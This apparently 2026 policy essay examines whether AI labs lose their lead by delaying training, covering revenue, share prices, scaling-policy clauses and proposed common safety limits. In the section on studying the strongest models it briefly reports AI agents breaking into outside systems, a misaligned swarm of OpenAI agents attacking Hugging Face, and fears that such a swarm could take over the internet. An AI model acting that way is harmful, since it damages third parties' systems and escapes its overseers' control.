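Anthropic's revenue grew fastest while it was holding Mythos back. Yeni Şafak puts its growth at 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, after Fable 5 came out. The hold may still have cost Anthropic revenue. It was already struggling to serve its existing customers that spring, so a better model might have raised its prices more than the amount it sold. Growth was also so high that extra revenue from Mythos might not have stood out.

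The suspension of Fable 5 fell around the end of the second quarter and lasted eighteen days, a fifth of a quarter. But the model had only just come out, and customers could still use older versions of Claude. Measuring the lost revenue would require daily sales by model, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Anthropic's slower third quarter coincided with the summer pause. The freeze on new product features is a more plausible cause than the training pause, because most of that quarter's revenue came from models Anthropic had already trained. Other possible explanations that Mowshowitz mentions are weaker models, Anthropic's rules on keeping data and, according to some claims, lower AI use by customers in the summer. OpenAI also paused training, yet its revenue grew by almost half in the same quarter, so a pause of a few weeks evidently doesn't have to hurt sales right away.

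OpenAI's immediate problem after the August pause was too much demand. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to save computing power for existing ones. A company short of computing power loses little by delaying another model that needs a lot of it. It may even gain from a short training pause if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

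October and November look worse for OpenAI. Its run rate stayed at about $50 billion for the two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If sales had kept growing at the third quarter's rate, about 50% a quarter, the run rate would have reached

50 × 1.5<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ $66 billion

by the end of November. The shortfall of $16 billion a year corresponds to about $1.2 billion every four weeks. But it would be a mistake to blame all of this on the missing model. OpenAI had cut its prices, Google and Anthropic had released strong competitors, and the earlier growth rate was unlikely to last for long. GPT-6.2 Astra was also on sale for the last two weeks of the period. The real cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a fraction of the shortfall, and we don't know how large a fraction.

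### Did Google move ahead because Anthropic slowed down?

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of October, and Google held the top three places on Arena a month later. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, so it is easy to link the delay to Google's success.

The dates don't fit the claim that Anthropic's delay gave Google the lead. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, 12 days before the announcement. The prospectus had mentioned the delay on 26 October, just before Carbon took the lead, but Google must have trained Carbon well before then. More importantly, the run that Anthropic delayed was due to start in November, so it couldn't have produced a competitor to Carbon or Neon that month.

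Google also did not finish the month ahead on every measure. Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released, and Neon scored four points less. Google did lead on Arena, but Fable 5.2 was already for sale when people voted there. Anthropic's summer pause came early enough to affect its autumn models, so it could have helped Google a little. But Anthropic regained first place in November with a model from that period, which suggests that any effect was small.

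A reported shift in developers' spending from Anthropic to Google is weaker evidence still, because it rests on a single day. One large customer, a temporary discount or an outage can change a day's spending without a lasting shift. Developers who read about the delay on 30 November also had no immediate reason to switch, since it didn't make the existing Claude models worse. In August, Anthropic had nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel. A fall in that share over several months, especially among customers who had previously used Claude, would be much better evidence.

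The delay could start to affect rankings in 2027. If Anthropic needs 26 weeks from the start of pretraining to release, like Lab A in the earlier example, a run begun in mid-November would have led to a new model in about May. A six-week delay would push that release to around the end of June. If a rival released an equally good model in between, it would take first place because of Anthropic's delay.

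### What investors made of it

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, up 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors seemed to welcome the delay, or at least not to mind it.

But the prospectus had told investors about the delay five weeks earlier, so the price should already have reflected most of the expected cost. The index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later in the day. That timing is consistent with index funds buying near the close, though other investors could have caused it.

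The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so there is little history to compare the day with. Anthropic had sold them at $83 each, and they opened on 19 November at about $111, 34% higher. Even after the day's jump, they were roughly 4% below that opening price.

Anthropic's value before the listing is also hard to interpret. It fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause in between. The article attributes the fall to slowing growth and the risk that AI models become interchangeable. The value was still far higher than in April, when Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, put it at about $380 billion. Nolan also suggested that holding Mythos back could benefit Anthropic in the long run. A reputation for having a model too powerful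 to sell may attract investors and customers. If it does, publicity offset part of the cost of holding Mythos back, but we can't separate that from the effect of Anthropic's soaring revenue.

### Can outsiders check a delay?

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule, and the same objection applies to any delay in training. Anthropic also decides alone when its security is good enough to begin pretraining, and outsiders can't see when it starts. They can estimate how much power a data centre uses, but they can't tell which model its chips are training.

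The best reply to doubts about the delay is that Anthropic put it in its prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus that affect the value of the shares, and regulators can act too. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that before a company sells shares, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission may ask it to substantiate its claims and expand its discussion of the risks. Tech Trenches accepts that this legal risk makes it likely that Anthropic did delay something.

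The legal risk makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it is weaker evidence of how long the delay was. The prospectus gives the length only as "more than a month" and doesn't include the old schedule. Anthropic could have used either an ambitious internal target or a realistic one as the original date. Suppose its managers had hoped to start in November, but its engineers didn't expect to be ready before mid-December. A January start would then delay the run by a few weeks at most, though the company could truthfully describe it as a move from November to January. Amodei's essay, which gives the figure of six weeks, came out after the share sale and isn't part of the prospectus.

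How much a company loses by delaying depends partly on why it delayed. A company that has to wait for chips anyway gives up nothing by calling the wait a safety measure. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several reasons that cynics suggested for the summer's pauses, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before selling shares. He also takes seriously the possibility that the companies were simply worried by what they saw in their models. More than one of these reasons could apply.

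OpenAI's pauses are even harder to check in one respect, because it hasn't published a prospectus. But outsiders can follow a release more easily than a training run. They knew about the plan for GPT-6.1 Astra and could see that it hadn't been released by the end of October. Access to a model already on sale, like Fable 5, is easier still to follow, because customers notice at once when it stops working.

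The 14-day wait takes place entirely inside Anthropic, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody has committed to keeping or publishing a log of which research jobs use the new model. An embedded evaluator could do this if Anthropic gave it access to the computing clusters' records.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. For training runs, that could be fairly simple. Each company could tell an evaluator in advance when it plans to start each run and how ready its chips and data are, then report every change. The evaluator could then confirm how long a delay lasted, and whether the company could have started on time, without revealing the schedule to competitors.

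## Which kind of lead does the argument against slowing need?

The argument against slowing is strongest when "lead" means the time between a careful developer reaching a dangerous capability and a careless rival reaching it. A company only has to stay close to the front to study advanced models, influence the industry or pay for research. Anthropic's scaling policy comes close to describing the kind of lead the argument needs, but it doesn't specify a length.

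### When Anthropic has promised to wait

In Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes one promise that depends on being ahead. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise no longer applies once Anthropic stops believing it has "a significant lead".

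Section 3.6 defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. The new speed has to be double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if developers normally make training 9 times more powerful in a year, through more computing and better algorithms, they would have to make it 81 times more powerful. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

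The lead in Appendix A is therefore a lead in time to a fixed level of ability, and it includes unreleased models. First place on a benchmark index or in revenue doesn't count. But Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant", and the length matters a great deal. Suppose Anthropic is *g* weeks ahead, the rival keeps its speed and a lead counts as significant only if it is longer than *L* weeks. Then

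longest delay the promise can require = *g* − *L*.

With a lead of 13 weeks, Anthropic might have to wait up to nine weeks if *L* is 4, but only one week if *L* is 12. If *L* is 26, the duty never begins.

The standard of proof also makes the duty unlikely to apply. The duty starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence about its rivals, but a change in Anthropic's beliefs is enough to end it.

| What Anthropic knows about rivals that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What it has promised |
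|---|---|
| Clear evidence that there are none | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, while its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that all of them can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| At least one is careless | No duty to delay |
| Too little to tell | No duty to delay |

METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Even if she is right, Anthropic would probably be in one of the last two rows, because OpenAI may be only weeks or months from the same level, or already past it. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the promises don't cover. If it goes ahead at high risk and relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the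 company, must approve the reasoning.

Anthropic has gradually widened this exception for rivals. GovAI recounts that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic needed a reason to weaken its strong protections under both versions, but now it starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or it has a clear lead.

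### OpenAI's clause and Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

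A rival's release triggers this clause, regardless of OpenAI's own rank, so OpenAI couldn't invoke it just because a competitor might be about to overtake it. Outsiders can usually see a release. Anthropic's exception covers rivals that will "soon" have a dangerous model, which is much harder to check.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule that would apply to both the leader and its followers. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. More limits would follow, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

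Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, and a model in the range that worries him would give it about 50%.

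Perplexity is a poor guide to overall ability. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it covers only pretraining and barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't comparable. Measuring loss per character would fix that, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*, Pachocki also didn't specify the first limit or when it should take effect.

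A common limit would use up the leader's lead, even if every company obeyed it. Suppose the leader reaches the limit *g* months before its follower, and the industry meets the safety milestone *w* months after the leader arrives. When the leader can move on, its lead is

*g* − *w*, or zero if *w* is longer than *g*.

If only the leader waits, a four-month lead shrinks to one month after three months and disappears after four. Equal waiting periods can leave the lead intact. Pachocki's proposal requires more of the leader. A rival that refused to sign could still overtake everyone who did, so the argument against slowing would still apply, but only to rivals outside the agreement.

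### Which lead each reason depends on

| Reason for staying ahead | Lead it depends on | Would near parity do? |
|---|---|---|
| Studying dangerous behaviour in AI | A strong unreleased model, or access to one | Yes, if the behaviour appears well before it can cause a catastrophe |
| Influencing other companies and the law | Reputation and commercial weight | Mostly, though a visible lead helps when proposing a joint slowdown |
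| Paying for research | Revenue or investors' money | Yes |
| Keeping a careless rival from reaching a dangerous capability first | Time to that capability, over that rival | No |

**Studying the strongest models.** Anthropic fears that responsible developers who fall behind will no longer be able to do safety research. Amodei's September essay says such research needs advanced models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

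This is a good reason to have a model that shows the dangerous behaviour, but several companies had one in 2026. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems that year. A company two months behind could have studied much the same failures two months later.

Whether those two months matter depends on how soon the failures become catastrophic. Amodei was especially worried by the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He estimated that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If a company two months behind needed that time to build a comparable model, it would still have 4 to 10 months to study the problem.

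Researchers don't always need their own model, either. METR examined Anthropic's internal models without building any. But outsiders need the developer's permission, and usually can't retrain a model to test a fix.

The need for safety research is a weak argument against the delays of 2026 but a strong one against a pause lasting years. Anthropic once promised to protect its models against state-backed hackers before they reached certain capabilities. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the company's new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that keeping this promise could have meant pausing "potentially for years". At 15 to 24 points a year on Epoch's index, the frontier would move 30 to 48 points in two years, compared with two or three in six weeks. A company that far behind might well have no model capable of the newest failures.

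**Influencing the industry and the law.** Anthropic's history suggests that a company can influence both without leading. It published the first scaling policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the strongest public model. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's later success may have encouraged some of those companies, but it was behind when it set the example.

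In his November essay, Amodei says that when a good practice leads someone to join Anthropic, he spreads the practice by asking them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. This requires a company people want to work for, which isn't always the one with the best model. Mowshowitz concludes that a company can run this race to the top "from second (or co-first) place". He also thinks that even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the whole industry.

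Karnofsky gives a better reason for wanting first place. The leader can propose a draw most credibly, because a company that is losing may just want to stop the winner. This only works if other companies know who is ahead, so a secret internal lead wouldn't help.

Two cases from 2026 fit his view only loosely. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game", as Karpf (2026) put it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal, and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. When OpenAI proposed common limits in November, its best model was second on the Artificial Analysis index, and early reports mentioned no other developer that agreed. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than accepting a limit on training, so the difference in responses may have nothing to do with rank.

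In Karnofsky's experience, lawmakers care a lot about whether a precaution would hold back the industry, and they find it easier to require what developers already do. A company therefore has to show that it can take the precaution and stay competitive. Staying nearly level with its rivals would be enough.

More influence doesn't necessarily lead to stronger laws. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who complains that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. GovAI's researchers had already argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic was obliged to push harder for regulation. They agree that no company can solve the problem alone, which is why they want rules for all companies.

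**Paying for research.** This depends on money, and safety research takes only a small part of it. Suppose Anthropic had devoted 12% of all its spending on compute and infrastructure to safety in the first half of 2026, the share it reported for its AI-driven research in one July week. The cost would have been

0.12 × $8.95 billion ≈ $1.1 billion,

or about 7% of its revenue. (The true share may differ, and staff cost extra.) Building the models to study costs much more. But OpenAI built some of the strongest models of 2026 although Anthropic overtook it in revenue, so a company can pay for frontier work without the highest sales.

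**Keeping a careless rival from getting there first.** This is the only one of the four reasons for which near parity isn't enough. If the rival is a few days behind, the careful company's head start is almost worthless. But a lead doesn't make anyone safer unless the leader uses the time, for instance to help others prepare. With Mythos, Anthropic gave selected partners about four months to strengthen their defences. If defenders need *D* months with a new model before a careless rival has an equal one, then

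time the leader can afford to lose = *g* − *D*.

Epoch's average for the United States' lead over China is seven months. If defenders need four of those months, the leader could give up three, which is enough for a six-week delay. If the leader is only three months ahead of another American company, defenders would be one month short even if it never slowed down. Going faster might add a few weeks, but persuading the American rival to be careful would help more.

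These figures are only illustrative. China may be closer in cyberattack capability than on a general index, and nobody knows whether four months was long enough. Defence also works better against some dangers than others. Partners can repair their software before hackers get a stronger model, but there is no obvious equivalent defence against a rival that automates its research.

### One word, several leads

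The argument against slowing has three steps:

1. If a careful company slows down, it will lose its lead.
2. If a careless rival takes the lead, the world will be more dangerous.
3. So if a careful company slows down, the world will be more dangerous.

The easiest evidence to find for the first step is in sales or public rankings. The second step is most convincing when it refers to a lead in a dangerous capability. If "lead" changes meaning between the two steps, the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation.

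Anthropic, for example, gave up a public lead when it held back Mythos. That supports the argument's first step in the commercial sense. But its researchers kept using the model, so holding it back gave no rival a head start on automating AI research. Losing those months was a sacrifice for the company, but it doesn't show that the world became more dangerous.

The rival in the argument can also change. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, but Anthropic's closest rivals are American. If Anthropic loses first place to Google or OpenAI because of the November delay, that won't be evidence that China is about to lead.

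In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, given that manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. A country could lose first place on Epoch's index without losing its ability to defend itself.

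People who favour slowing can make the same mistake in the other direction. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply while it held back Mythos, and its shares went up on the day it announced the training delay. Neither fact shows that delaying training leaves the company's internal lead unharmed.

### Do the leads stand or fall together?

Defenders of the argument can reply that each kind of lead helps a company gain the others. A company with the best model earns more, buys more chips, attracts better researchers and builds the next model sooner. If it loses one of these advantages, it will eventually lose the others, so it hardly matters which lead the argument means. Karnofsky adds that if Anthropic paused alone, it would spur on other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. Some companies not far behind would see the pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

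How fast the loss spreads is crucial. Suppose that each week of lost lead costs the company a further *f* weeks the next time round the loop, another *f*<sup>2</sup> weeks the time after, and so on. For *f* below 1, an initial loss of *w* weeks grows to

total loss = *w* / (1 − *f*).

For a six-week delay to use up a 13-week lead, *f* would have to be about 0.54, meaning that each week lost would cause a further loss of more than half a week in the next round. If *f* were 0.2, the total loss would be only 7.5 weeks. If it were 1 or more, the loss would keep growing, and even a short delay could eventually erase the lead.

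In late 2026, Anthropic had the highest revenue, OpenAI had the most users and Google led on Arena. If one kind of lead quickly and reliably brought the others, one company should have led on almost everything by then. xAI's strength in compute ended up helping Anthropic, which rented xAI's chips. While Anthropic held Mythos back, it lost the public lead but gained revenue and chips. Any further loss from those months is too small to see.

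This pattern could still arise if one kind of lead produces another slowly. The full loop from chips to revenue and back to chips takes roughly one and a half to three years. Anthropic's lead in revenue appeared only in 2026, and its computing power may overtake OpenAI's in early 2027, which fits that explanation. A two-year pause would give the whole loop time to work against the company.

The faster loop, in which each model speeds up research on the next, is harder to judge. Mythos doesn't test it, because Anthropic kept using the model. The delay to pretraining is a better test, but the results won't arrive until 2027. The 14-day wait will also show little unless new models start to speed up research much more, which would strengthen the reply.

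Karnofsky's prediction about rivals is also difficult to test. He made it in February and acknowledged that the situation could change. By September, several leading executives publicly supported slowing down. It's hard to point to a company that raised money or recruited staff because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused, although outsiders might not notice if one had.

### Would an industry-wide slowdown protect the incumbents?

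Some smaller developers have the opposite worry, that slowing down would preserve the largest companies' lead. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report from September 2026, quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a research organisation backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. After a freeze, he argues, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share".

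This is consistent with the claim that slowing lets rivals take the frontier. A company may lose customers if it slows alone but keep them if everyone else slows too. Amodei means to reassure the leading companies by promising that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice "commercial advantage", but Bellamy sees their keeping that advantage as the problem.

How far the objection holds depends on the rule. If every company had to stop at its present level, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. Equal waiting periods would also tend to preserve the gap. Under a common limit on capability, the leaders would have to stop but the institute could continue, and it would catch up in six months if it kept its speed. Such a limit could make the models more equal than an unrestricted race would.

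Even if a limit on capability made models equal, it wouldn't remove companies' other advantages. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would favour the labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. OpenAI would still have more than a billion users, and customers would have less reason to try a newcomer whose model was only as good. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that shut-out rivals can only sell themselves to an incumbent or go out of business.

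Frosst's phrase "privately coordinated" also raises a legal problem. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in September, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI and that the deal will delay improvements to paid subscriptions. A public law could avoid some of this suspicion and exempt developers who are still well below a dangerous level. The objection is mostly about fair competition, so it is a reason to write the rule carefully, but it doesn't show that the world would be safer without one.

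### What about a ban?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence don't want anyone to win the race to build it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. Supporters take little comfort in a careful company leading, because that company may also lose control of such a system.

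Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a related criticism of Amodei's plan, which relies on testing models one by one. They argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators might give companies a "stamp of approval" for dangerous work. If Westover and Sheffield are right, a careful developer's advantage over a careless one is smaller than it looks, because neither can recognise every dangerous model.

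An American ban wouldn't bind China. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wants to negotiate a joint freeze on training and releasing new models. Amodei thinks any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's military survival. For him, the important lead is therefore the time it would take the other side to gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. That time could be much longer or shorter than the gap between two models on an index.

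### Why do the companies leave the lead undefined?

Anthropic has a good reason for some of the vagueness. Karnofsky writes that the company finds it very hard to know how safe or even how capable its competitors are, especially when they are still training a model or using it only internally. Anthropic concedes in Appendix A that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

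But this explains only why Anthropic doesn't know how long its lead is, not why it hasn't decided how long a lead must be to count as significant. It could promise, for example, to delay while its best estimate put it at least three months ahead, without knowing today what that estimate will be.

Karnofsky answers that fixed commitments often go wrong. Under the old policy, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models were below the thresholds, because crossing one could have forced the company to stop. A fixed minimum could create similar pressure to conclude that a rival was close behind. That is a fair point, but without a number, staff would still have a reason to see rivals as close, and outsiders would find it harder to notice a convenient change of mind. Karnofsky doesn't think Appendix A achieves much, good or bad, and regards it mainly as a statement of intentions.

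The vagueness does help the company by letting it decide for itself when the duty starts and ends. Karpf objects more generally to letting AI companies regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. A shared slowdown might help Anthropic keep its position. That motive doesn't explain why Anthropic has also delayed training unilaterally, although a six-week delay is a small setback for a company that leads in revenue.

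OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which suggests that companies could reduce their uncertainty about one another if they wanted to. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety standards more urgent. Anthropic and Google could publish similar figures, or give them to an evaluator who works with all three.

Better information would settle the matter only if the lead is Amodei's real reason for opposing a pause. Mowshowitz, taking up a request from the blogger Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant developer. If he would, his objection is about rivals, and he should be able to say how far behind they would have to be for him to accept a pause. If he wouldn't, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely,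 and no lead would change his mind.
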